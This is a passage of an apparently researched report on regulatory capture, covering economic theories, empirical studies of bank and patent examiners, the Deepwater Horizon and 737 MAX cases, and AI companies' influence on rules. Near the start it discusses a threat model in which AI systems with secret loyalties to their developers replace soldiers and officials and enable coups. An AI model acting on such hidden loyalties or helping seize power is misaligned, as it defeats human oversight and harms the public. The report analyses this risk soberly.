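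The exercise is about who builds a technology, and a private company could build general AI without capturing a government or regulator. Its method is still a good model, because the author published the cases and showed how each choice changed the answer.

### Objections to the calculation

Country-years are not independent. Whatever protected Sweden from its largest firms in 1985 probably protected it in 1986 too, so the second year adds little information. In the extreme case, each country is either vulnerable or immune for the whole period, and the thirty democracies count as thirty observations instead of 2,250. The upper bound then becomes 3 / 30, so up to a tenth of such countries could be vulnerable even though none has fallen yet. The real dependence between years is probably much weaker, because leaders, laws and firms change over 75 years, but 1.3 percent per decade is still more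 precise than the data justify.

Gaps in the historical record also make the count too low. If historians would detect only half of all cases, the upper bound when no cases are recorded doubles to 2.6 percent per country per decade. Estimates of lawmaking capture that start from famous scandals are too high, because they leave out countries where large firms gained nothing unusual. The 1999 survey avoids this bias by interviewing firms in nearly every country of one region.

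Capture comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no count also loses information. Reporting the rate at several thresholds, as with the 20, 50 and 75 percent above, partly fixes this.

The most serious objection to using these base rates is that AI companies may be unlike any past firms. Earlier attempts to seize power failed when soldiers, officials or voters wouldn't cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them, and developers could build in secret loyalties to themselves. If so, the low historical rate depends on a need for human cooperation that may disappear. The objection is sound, but it applies only to AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, and only if governments let it do that work. It is much weaker for capture through lobbying, donations and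 jobs, which AI companies can use in the same way as oil companies.

### What a base rate is still good for

Forecasters can check their estimates against a base rate. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he calls "very made up". The estimate has no time limit and covers coups by presidents as well as by companies.

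Suppose someone held that a company alone had a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, of taking over the US government within ten years, which is a stronger claim than Davidson's. For that to be true, the special features of AI would have to multiply the odds by about eight if the starting point is the upper bound of 1.3 percent, or by about 25 if it is the corrected estimate of 0.44 percent. Replacing most soldiers with machines that obey one company might plausibly have an effect that large, but a bigger lobbying budget would not, since the firms in the historical record already had large ones.

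## Why would a regulator come to serve the industry it regulates?

A regulator can come to serve an industry without anyone paying a bribe. A handful of firms care a lot about its decisions while millions of customers barely notice them, and the regulator often has to ask those firms for the facts it needs. Most theories of capture build on one or both of these imbalances. The theories differ in their assumptions about voters, politicians and officials, and therefore in where they predict capture will be worst.

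### Ten firms against 100 million consumers

A rule might bring ten firms $100 million each and cost 100 million consumers $15 each. The firms would gain $1 billion and the consumers would lose $1.5 billion. If both sides spent on lobbying in proportion to their stakes, the consumers would win. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why the consumers will probably not lobby at all.

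A favourable law is a collective good, meaning that everyone in the group benefits from it, including members who did nothing to obtain it. Each member is therefore tempted to leave the work to the others. In Olson's analysis, a member has reason to pay for the good alone if

F > C / V

where V is the good's value to the whole group, C is the cost of obtaining it, and F is the member's share of V. In other words, the member's own gain must exceed the entire cost.

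Suppose a successful lobbying campaign costs either side $20 million. For each firm, F is 0.1 and C / V is 0.02, so any one of the ten could pay for the whole campaign and still be $80 million better off. For each consumer, F is one hundred-millionth and C / V is about 0.013. Twenty cents from every consumer would pay for the campaign and save each of them $15. But one person's twenty cents will not change the result, so a self-interested consumer will not contribute.

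Even small groups spend less on lobbying than would be best for them, because each firm ignores the benefit to the others. A group with one very large member does better, since that member may pay for most of the lobbying while the smaller ones benefit for free. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Large groups can organise if they offer members something outsiders can't get. The American Medical Association gave doctors help with malpractice suits and a journal that 89 percent of doctors in a Michigan survey received. Its political power was a by-product of these services. An industry with few firms can organise without such benefits. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

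Olson's logic predicts that particular industries will win many narrow favours, but he did not conclude that business as a whole dominates politics. All the companies in a country form a large group, which has the same difficulty organising as consumers do. The National Association of Manufacturers got about half its money from 5 percent of its members, and American business failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of welfare programmes. This fits Mark Smith's finding that American business was weakest on the issues that united it.

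The argument depends on people acting out of self-interest, and Olson admits that it is little help in explaining religious or philanthropic groups. People who join an environmental group because they care about rivers are not weighing their dues against their share of the benefit. Once such citizen groups exist, they can also hold their own against business groups, as Hojnacki and colleagues found in Washington. Group size is therefore a better guide to which groups will organise than to which will win.

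### What do industries want, and how do they pay?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler used Olson's logic to explain regulation itself. Most economists had assumed that governments regulate in order to correct failures of the market. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He assumed that politicians, firms and voters all pursue their own interests rationally, and he listed four things that an industry may want from the state:

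- **Money.** American airlines received $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies through 1968, even when they carried no mail.
- **Control over new rivals.** The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start since its creation in 1938.
- **Help against substitutes.** Butter producers want the state to suppress margarine. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they competed with the railroads by serving two or more stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.
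- **Fixed prices.** When an industry has many firms, some of them will undercut an agreed price unless the law forbids it.

Stigler expected industries to want control over market entry more than cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it. His example is the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. A cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry as the quota, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new firm.

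Political parties are the sellers in the market for regulation, and they need votes and resources. An industry can supply campaign donations, fund-raising help and jobs for party workers. Stigler also suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can reward a politician who is a lawyer by hiring his firm, but would have to bribe one who is a doctor.

Voters do not punish politicians for doing favours for industry, because few voters know about any one favour and they choose a representative for many issues at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten rich enemies, while the people those favours would have hurt are unlikely to notice the refusal, let alone vote as a bloc.

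Even an industry that wins favorable regulation does not get everything a private cartel would want. Small firms can deliver votes too, so politicians give them more than their share of the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. Regulation also causes procedural delays and gives a say to outsiders, such as towns that want to keep an unprofitable railway line.

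Some firms seek rules, as Stigler expected. *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, mentions that Hewlett-Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. But many industries have fought the creation of the agencies that regulate them. Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, writes in ProMarket that industries resisted the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the 1930s and the safety and environmental rules of the 1970s. Once the rules existed, the same industries usually had a large part in administering them. Stigler's theory is therefore better at explaining how agencies behave than why they exist.

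The theory also fits some kinds of regulation better than others. The blog Conversable Economist points out that Stigler wrote when much American regulation controlled prices and entry, as in airlines and trucking. Environmental and safety rules apply to many industries at once, so no single industry can easily control them. In renewable energy and biofuels, Peltzman sees "reverse capture", in which the regulator creates the industry.

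### Why would a politician stop short of the monopoly price?

Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) gives consumers some influence. A politician sets an industry's price, p, to maximise political support, M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers vote, and increases with profit, because the industry rewards politicians who help it. Profit depends on the price, π = f(p). It is zero at the competitive price, which just covers costs, and highest at the monopoly price.

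At the best price for the politician, a small change in either direction brings no more support:

M_p + M_π × f′(p) = 0

Here M_p is the direct effect of a small price rise on consumers' support (negative), M_π is the support gained from a little more profit (positive), and f′(p) is the extra profit from the price rise. For the sum to be zero, f′(p) must be positive, so profit must still be rising at the chosen price. Profit stops rising at the monopoly price, so the politician will choose a lower one. The price will be above the competitive level if a small rise from that level wins more support through added profit than it loses among consumers.

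In an invented example of this trade-off, a product costs $20 to make and buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Profit is then (p − 20) × (100 − p). Assume that each dollar of profit adds one point of support and that consumers' anger subtracts (p − 20)² points.

| Price | Profit | Support lost among consumers | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (competitive) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $30 | 700 | 100 | 600 |
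| $40 | 1,200 | 400 | 800 |
| $50 | 1,500 | 900 | 600 |
| $60 (monopoly) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

The politician picks $40. Cutting the price from $60 to $59 would cost the industry only $1 of profit but would win back 79 points among consumers, so a politician who granted a full monopoly would lose support overall. If consumers' anger counted three times as much, the best price would fall to $30. If it counted for nothing, the politician would choose $60, so total capture is the extreme case in which a politician can ignore consumers.

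A compromise price can still be the result of capture. At $40 the industry keeps three quarters of the monopoly profit, and consumers pay twice what the product costs to make. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, capture is weak if consumers are still better off than they would be without regulation, and strong if they are worse off. The capture here is weak if the industry would otherwise have charged $60, and strong if competition would have kept the price at $20.

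Peltzman's model also predicts which industries politicians will regulate. In the table, a politician gains 800 points by moving the price to $40 from either extreme, but only 200 by moving it from $30 or $50. Regulation should therefore be most common in industries that would otherwise be very competitive, where producers will be grateful for it, or close to monopoly, where consumers will be grateful.

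The same reasoning applies to safety if p stands for the risk that a product imposes on the public. Weaker rules save the firm money but lose the politician votes. However, people notice a price whenever they pay it, whereas they may not notice a risk until there is an accident. A politician could therefore allow risk to rise close to the industry's preferred level without losing much support.

Peltzman saw the political balance shift in American trucking. In 1971 he served on a government committee that wanted more competition among truckers and railroads. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most House members had truckers and a truckers' union branch in their districts, and the proposal failed. In 1975 Ford, now president, made the same reform a priority, and within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's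 list. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation, which had made falling prices popular, and to bankrupt railroads, which were costing Congress billions of dollars.

The truckers also don't fit Olson's theory well. There were still about 16,000 licensed carriers in 1959, which by his logic is far too many to organise easily, yet they and their union scared Congress in 1971. They could offer votes in nearly every district, which ten large firms with a few headquarters cannot.

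### What does the agency know that the legislature doesn't?

Stigler and Peltzman did not distinguish between an agency and the legislature above it. Laffont and Tirole built a model around that distinction in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991). In the model, Congress wants to serve the public but cannot see how efficient a regulated firm is. The agency sometimes finds out, and the firm may reward it for keeping quiet.

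In the model, a firm is either efficient or inefficient by nature, and an inefficient firm's cost per unit is higher by Δβ. Managers can lower costs further through effort, e, which they dislike. The money needed to compensate them, ψ(e), grows faster as effort increases. Congress sees the final cost but cannot tell how far effort has lowered it.

An efficient firm can exploit this by pretending to be inefficient. It reaches the inefficient firm's cost with less effort, e − Δβ, but collects payment for the full effort, e. Its gain is

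Φ = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

Φ is also the most the firm would spend to keep the agency silent, because the firm loses this gain if Congress learns the truth. Suppose that ψ(e) = e² / 2 and that Congress expects an effort of 10 from an inefficient firm. If the gap in costs, Δβ, is 1, then Φ is 50 − 40.5, or 9.5. Φ is 18 with a gap of 2, 32 with a gap of 4, and 0 with no gap. A larger gap lets the firm avoid more work when Congress doesn't know about it, so the agency's silence is worth more to the firm.

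Firms seldom reward officials with cash. Laffont and Tirole list later jobs with the firm, friendships, a promise not to criticise the agency in public, and donations to politicians who have influence over it. These are inefficient ways to reward someone. If the firm must spend $2 to give an official something worth $1 to him, a firm with $18 at stake can offer him at most $9 worth of favours without losing money.

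Congress can respond by paying the agency a bonus of 9 for evidence that the firm is efficient. It can also reduce the stake, Φ, by demanding less effort from the firm. With an effort of 6 and a gap of 2, Φ falls from 18 to 10. But the firm then has less reason to save money, and its contract comes closer to "cost-plus", in which the government covers whatever the firm spends. Laffont and Tirole therefore predict that the threat of capture will make regulation worse even if nobody ever corrupts an official, a harm that a researcher who looks only for visible favours would miss.

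Ignorance in Congress also helps some groups more than others. In both the earlier version and the journal version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation. For example, if a monopoly's production pollutes a river, an uninformed Congress settles for lower output, which suits local environmentalists, and pays the firm more than necessary. The firm and the environmentalists therefore both want the agency to keep Congress uninformed. Stronger environmentalists can even increase the firm's profit if the country cannot do without its product. Customers who want plentiful supply at a low price gain nothing from the agency's silence, so in this model they have no power over the agency.

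These results depend on Congress acting for the public once it knows the facts, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. If the industry has won over Congress, even an honest agency may change little. The model also assumes that the agency can hide evidence but not invent it.

### Can a regulator be captured without being paid?

Marver Bernstein, a political scientist, argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that agencies decline with age. He divided their lives into four stages:

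1. **Gestation.** Reformers campaign, sometimes for decades, until a crisis or scandal produces a law, which is often vague.
2. **Youth.** The new agency is energetic but inexperienced. It faces well-funded opponents just as the public loses interest.
3. **Maturity.** Officials settle into routine, seek good relations with the industry and begin to worry about its prosperity.
4. **Old age.** The agency mainly protects the industry, until another scandal starts the process again.

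In Bernstein's theory, an agency can be captured without corruption if the public stops paying attention and officials prefer to avoid conflict. The theory predicts that older agencies will be more captured than young ones, and Richard Olney made a similar prediction to a railroad president in 1892. But an agency's age can't explain which industry will benefit when it regulates two rival industries. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads, yet Peltzman found that by about 1970 the main beneficiaries of its rules were truckers and their unionised workers.

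In Weingast's (1978) model, whom an agency serves depends on the public's attention rather than the agency's age. Politicians serve a mass of voters for as long as those voters reward them on the issue. If the voters stop, producers come to dominate the agency, though it can recover if voters start rewarding politicians on the issue again. This model fits the trucking reforms better than Bernstein's steady decline does, because an agency more than ninety years old lost much of its power to protect the industry once high prices became a political problem.

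Officials can also come to think like the people they regulate. In a chapter of the book that Carpenter and Moss edited, the legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". He argues that regulators are more willing to accept an argument from people they see as members of their own group (identity), look up to (status), or know socially (relationships). His main example is American finance before the 2008 crisis, when bankers and their regulators often had similar training and shared a faith in markets.

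Kwak assumes that officials are sincere but that nobody can judge every argument purely on its merits. He therefore expects cultural capture to be strongest where questions are complex and evidence is inconclusive. Cultural capture is a weak explanation in one respect, because a regulator who agrees with an industry may simply have heard a good argument. A useful check would be to see whether officials accept the same argument from an unknown critic.

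Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, described "information capture" in a 2010 article. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they ignore an important one. But the law sets no general limit on how much a company can send. If a company submits 10,000 pages and an official can assess 20 pages an hour, reading them takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The agency can avoid some of this work by negotiating with the company before proposing the rule. A small public-interest group may give up trying to follow the argument.

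Under Wagner's theory, a regulator can come to serve industry even if its officials are honest and have no sympathy for the firms. The theory predicts that technical rules with long records will favour whoever can afford to produce and read the most documents. It also implies that more information doesn't always help the government, as it helps Congress in Laffont and Tirole's model. Forcing firms to disclose more is a sensible answer to secrecy, but it would increase the best-funded firms' advantage unless the agency also gets more staff or the power to limit what firms submit.

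### What if politicians are squeezing the firms?

In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), the economist and lawyer Fred McChesney argued that politicians can threaten firms with a harmful law and then take payment for dropping it. This added to Stigler's theory, in which firms pay politicians for favours.

Suppose a legislator proposes a tax that would cost an industry $500 million, then withdraws the bill after the firms donate $5 million. The law has not changed, and the firms are $5 million worse off than if nobody had proposed the tax, though to an outsider they seem to have bought their way out of it. One of McChesney's examples is a federal rule that would have made used-car dealers tell buyers about known defects. Congress had pushed the regulator to write a rule for the trade, then vetoed the rule in 1982 after heavy lobbying and donations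 from the dealers.

McChesney's theory assumes that the threat is believable and that the politician can keep the promise to drop it. Firms will pay less if another politician can make the same threat next year. Industries with valuable assets that they cannot easily move abroad are the most exposed. Having few firms helps an industry buy favours, but it also makes it easier for politicians to collect money from that industry.

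Large political donations are therefore weak evidence of capture on their own. It helps to know whether the firms or the politicians acted first, and whether the firms ended up better off than before the issue arose. This can be hard to establish even in court, as the conflicting South Korean rulings on Samsung's payments show. A dropped rule can also be a case of capture even when politicians demanded the money, because the public still loses a useful protection.

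### When should we expect strong capture?

The table lists conditions, drawn from the theories, that anyone can check for a given industry. The theories don't show how much weight each condition deserves, and the trucking case suggests that an industry can capture its regulator without some of them. Influence becomes strong capture only if the public would be better off without the regulation. For rules on prices and entry, that is most likely where competition would have worked well. For safety rules, strong capture requires something worse than weak standards, such as a rule that blocks stricter ones.

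| Condition that favours capture | Main source | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A few firms would receive most of the gain | Olson | Number of firms, and the largest one's share |
| The cost falls thinly on many people | Olson, Stigler | Loss per person |
| No organised group loses heavily | Stigler | Whether business customers, rival industries or campaigners oppose the firms |
| The firms can offer votes, money or jobs | Stigler | Donations, and employees in many electoral districts |
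| Voters are not paying attention | Peltzman, Weingast | News coverage, and whether candidates campaign on the issue |
| The legislature depends on the agency for facts, and the agency depends on the firms | Laffont and Tirole | Independent testing, audits and powers to demand documents |
| Firms can reward officials cheaply | Laffont and Tirole | Later jobs in the industry, and limits on them |
| The agency is old and the crisis that created it is forgotten | Bernstein | Its age, and the date of the last major reform |
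| Officials admire the industry and share its background | Kwak | Where officials trained, and whom they consult |
| Firms can submit unlimited material that officials must consider | Wagner | Length of submissions compared with the agency's staff |

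## How often are regulators found to be captured when the claim is tested?

Researchers have rarely proved that an industry captured a regulator, but they have tested the claim carefully at only a few agencies, nearly all of them American. The best studies test narrower claims, such as whether officials are lenient with firms that might hire them. American patent examiners seem to be, but the evidence suggests that American bank examiners are not.

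### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires evidence that the industry's own actions helped turn policy away from the public interest. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls this standard exceptionally demanding and says that probably no case meets it without controversy.

Easier tests have the opposite fault, because almost any regulation would count as capture. Every rule makes some people richer and others poorer, so a researcher can always find winners and accuse them of arranging the result. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Scholars later attributed this to the quiet influence of existing stations, which wanted to keep rivals out. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their book, that a closer look found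 essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, since it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

Moss and Carpenter also turn their distinction between weak and strong capture into a formula. Let B be a regulation's benefits, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. The regulation is worth having if B − K is above some cutoff, η, so capture is strong when

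C > B − K − η

Take η as zero, and suppose a safety rule brings benefits of $10 billion and costs $4 billion. Capture that wastes $5 billion is weak, because the public is still $1 billion better off with the rule. If the benefits were only $5 billion, capture that wasted $2 billion would be strong, because the public would be $1 billion worse off. Whether capture is weak or strong therefore depends on the rule's net benefit without capture as well as on how much influence the industry has. Moss and Carpenter report that credible evidence of strong or pervasive capture is hard to find, and they suspect both are rare.

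### Stigler's truckers and beauticians

Stigler's 1971 article offered only thin evidence for his theory. He compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s and found that they were looser where farmers relied more on trucks, and tighter where railroads carried freight over the short distances on which trucks competed with them most. He also looked at when states began to license occupations such as beauticians, dentists and embalmers. Larger occupations tended to be licensed earlier, as he expected if size brought political strength, but he called these results "not robust".

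Carrigan and Coglianese (2016) conclude in *Capturing Regulatory Reality* that Stigler exaggerated the power of business and implied "nearly an iron law" of business control that doesn't exist. Stigler's figures are consistent with business control, but also with regulation meant to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese cite Carpenter's explanation that states where trains travel long distances may allow heavier trucks because they have fewer people per square mile, so a heavy truck endangers fewer of them. Licensing could likewise have come first where the most people used a service and needed protection from bad practitioners.

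Within about ten years, Congress had removed many of the barriers to entry Stigler wrote about, which also counts against his theory. In The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler’s Economic Theory of Regulation*, Coglianese still thinks Stigler was partly right, and points out that Congress has passed very little environmental legislation since the 1970s. That may well reflect business power, but over Congress rather than regulators.

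### Two examiners for the same bank

Banking allows a cleaner test because, under US law, state and federal examiners inspect the same banks. Since the mid-1990s, they have alternated at most smaller state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. They apply identical rules and rate each bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern). The schedule is fixed in advance, so any difference between state and federal ratings can't be due to risky banks choosing the more lenient examiner.

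*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared 45,102 ratings that federal and state examiners gave 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did (standard error 0.011), about a third of the typical variation in one bank's ratings over time. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

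| Change in a bank's rating | Number | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 2,951 | 45% | 55% |
| Downgrade | 5,946 | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrade to 3, 4 or 5 | 2,730 | 69% | 31% |

State leniency seems to have done harm. Banks failed more often in states where the gap between federal and state ratings was larger. A bank was also more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated it much more harshly than state examiners had. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that federal strictness reduced lending, at least in the short run.

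The gap between state and federal examiners seems to have causes other than capture. State examiners were about 50 percent more lenient, relative to federal ones, when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that they were trying to protect the local economy. States with better-trained and more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. To test for a revolving door, Agarwal and colleagues collected examiners' career histories from a networking website. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, the most lenient states should have sent the most examiners into finance, but they sent the fewest.

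The gap in ratings appears in both versions of the paper, but the interpretation changed. In the 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states. In the version published in 2014, they reported no support for explanations based on regulators' self-interest, including the revolving door.

The comparison measures only the difference between state and federal examiners, so it would show no gap if banks had made both equally lenient. The banks were also small, with average assets of $95 million to $160 million in 1996, and a bank of that size has little to offer an official.

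### Patent examiners and their future employers

Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a temporary monopoly. Many leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications within each specialist unit roughly at random, so examiners can't pick easy cases from a favourite firm.

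Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6 to 17.6 percent) higher for firms that later hired them. The patents they granted these firms received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality, so the extra grants probably went to weaker inventions.

A firm's good work might lead an examiner both to approve its applications and to join it later. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that examiners might have joined but didn't. Examiners were also generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. Those who later left the patent office favoured firms near their old university, where many would have liked to return, but those who stayed did not. The favouritism was strongest in years when law firms were hiring.

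This is good evidence that the prospect of a job changes official decisions. It doesn't prove that the industry captured the patent office, because Tabakovic and Wollmann can't show that law firms did anything to cause this. The data would look the same whether there was an explicit deal, a tacit understanding or a social norm. The examiners who later left for law firms also handled only 7 percent of the applications, and most firms never hired an examiner.

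Patent examiners may differ from bank examiners because each has more power to grant a favor. A junior patent examiner decides almost alone, since supervisors mostly rubber-stamp the result, and the examiner's name appears on the letter to the law firm. Bank examiners work in teams, so no single examiner can promise a good rating.

### Can strictness get a regulator hired?

The revolving door could also make regulators tougher. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* explains that banks facing complex rules want to hire people who know those rules thoroughly, which gives ambitious officials a reason to write and enforce complex rules. Economists call this "regulatory schooling", as opposed to a quid pro quo in which officials trade leniency for jobs.

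Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used job moves to compare the two explanations. If banks were rewarding leniency, more regulators should leave for industry when enforcement is light. They found that more people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense, although the effect on departures from regulators was much smaller than the effect on arrivals. About 10 percent of the people in the sample moved between regulators and industry each year, according to Cochrane (2014).

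These figures describe the whole job market, so they don't show that strict individuals get better jobs. A crackdown makes every bank want compliance staff, including people who were personally lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite more direct evidence that law firms defending accused companies tend to hire the harsher prosecutors from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports little evidence of lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before and after a financial firm hired a former regulator. However, it covers only public enforcement, and a regulator is more likely to do a favour by not opening a case.

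Both explanations can be true, but of different jobs. A law firm that defends clients in court wants a formidable lawyer, while a firm that files hundreds of patents may mostly want a friendly examiner. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly argues that agencies should be treated differently. Of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest American public companies, 495 had worked in government. Many came from the armed forces or the Federal Reserve, and few or none from the environmental and aviation regulators. Only 128 had stayed in the sector where they worked as officials.

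### Do business comments change rules?

American agencies usually publish a draft rule and invite comments before they settle the final version. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, and compared what commenters asked for with how each rule changed. Agencies tended to move towards what businesses wanted, but didn't respond in the same way to other groups.

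That is evidence of influence, which is easier to establish than capture. Yackee and Yackee didn't measure whether the changes hurt the public, and some business comments must have pointed out real mistakes. Moss and Carpenter describe the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that an honest regulator of a complex industry may look biased because it can't do its job without the industry's information. The method could also miss the most successful lobbying, because a company that persuades officials before they publish a draft has no reason to ask for changes in its comments.

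### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Minerals Management Service, which was responsible for safety on offshore rigs, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them.

Several facts suggest that the oil industry had captured the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore drilling regulator, before the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. Government investigators found that officials had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. For years the agency let companies decide whether to adopt a formal system for managing safety. In 2009 it proposed making parts of such a system compulsory, and BP objected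 in writing. The rule was not yet in force when BP's well blew out.

These facts show misconduct and lobbying, but they don't show how much of the agency's weakness the industry caused. According to Moss and Carpenter, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan found that pressure in the industry's favour also came from voters and elected politicians, who had given the agency potentially conflicting goals. Many Americans wanted cheap fuel, and the Treasury wanted the revenue. President Obama had announced plans to open more of the coast to drilling about three weeks before the explosion. In going easy on drillers, the agency was at least partly doing what elected politicians wanted, so the case doesn't meet the standard of proof.

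### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees carry out many safety checks on its behalf, so Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had promised one customer, Southwest Airlines, a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived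 the FAA about the software. The FAA had left the software out of its report on pilot training, and the manuals didn't mention it.

The Boeing case comes much closer to the standard of proof than the oil spill does. Nobody disputes that the public wanted pilots to know about the software, and Boeing admitted to conduct that affected the FAA's decision. But deceiving a regulator on one question is different from winning it over, and Carpenter and Moss reserve the word "capture" for regulation that an industry bends consistently or repeatedly. A 2020 congressional investigation found other occasions when FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts, which makes capture of the FAA's oversight of Boeing plausible. It would probably be weak capture, since passengers were safer with flawed certification than they would have been with none.

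### Which remedies have worked?

After the spill, the Interior Department split the Minerals Management Service into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. This removed an obvious conflict of interest, but in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. In theory, having several regulators makes it harder for a firm to win them all over. If McCarty's argument is right, though, splitting an agency could also split its scarce experts and leave each part more dependent on the industry.

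Banking provides a better test of shared oversight. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' ratings became 0.081 points more favourable than those of similar national banks when state and federal examiners began taking turns instead of both supervising a bank all the time. A second regulator evidently doesn't help much if it replaces a stricter one half the time. Banks can also change regulators, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 after two of its regulators raised concerns about its lending.

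**Cooling-off periods** bar officials from working for a regulated firm for a year or two after they leave. A two-year ban could affect many people, since more than a third of the former officials in the CLS Blue Sky Blog study had joined their company within two years. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as an argument for a ban. A ban could put talented people off becoming examiners, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. They can't tell from their data whether the benefits of a ban would outweigh these losses.

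**Public advocates.** Some governments pay an office or an outside group to argue for consumers before a regulator. Moss and Carpenter report that the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz found such schemes work better when the advocates have expertise, legitimacy and a shared purpose. State and local officials can play a similar part for free. Susan Webb Yackee concluded from a study of the Department of Transportation that these officials' comments "may provide a foil to business interests".

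Publicity may be as effective as any of these reforms. Moss and Carpenter cite research showing that American mine safety regulators become more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. But this effect comes only after people have died, and it may fade when press coverage ends.

### Can anyone say how often agencies are captured?

There is no defensible estimate of how often regulators are captured. Researchers study agencies that keep unusually good records, such as the patent office, or that have just failed publicly, such as the Minerals Management Service. Neither group represents regulators in general. The studies also measure different things, such as bias in patent grants or the number of rules altered, so their results can't be combined into a single rate.

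The shortage of proven cases is weak evidence that capture is rare, because the standard of proof is hard to meet. Suppose that half of all agencies were captured, but researchers could prove it for only one captured agency in ten. If they investigated eight agencies chosen at random, they would have a 66 percent chance of proving capture at none of them. Moss and Carpenter may be right that strong capture is unusual, but they are judging from their knowledge of the cases, and nobody has yet measured how common it is.

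Researchers can estimate how much a particular incentive biases a particular kind of decision, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did. Doing the same elsewhere requires records of who made each decision, an independent measure of whether it was right, and nearly random matching of officials to firms, and few regulators meet all three conditions.

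## How have frontier AI developers influenced the rules that apply to them?

AI companies have helped weaken or delay several rules on frontier AI, but they have also lost major fights, including a 2025 push for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. No study has shown that they have captured a regulator. The most likely case of companies capturing a single rule is in California, where the governor vetoed a strict safety bill that most of the industry opposed, then signed a much milder one a year later.

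### Who regulates frontier AI in December 2026?

The United States has no federal statute written for frontier AI. Binding rules come from a few states and from the European Union, while Britain and the US government rely mostly on agreements with the developers.

| Place | Law or body | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Tests models by agreement with developers |
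| California | Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026 | Makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Imposes similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
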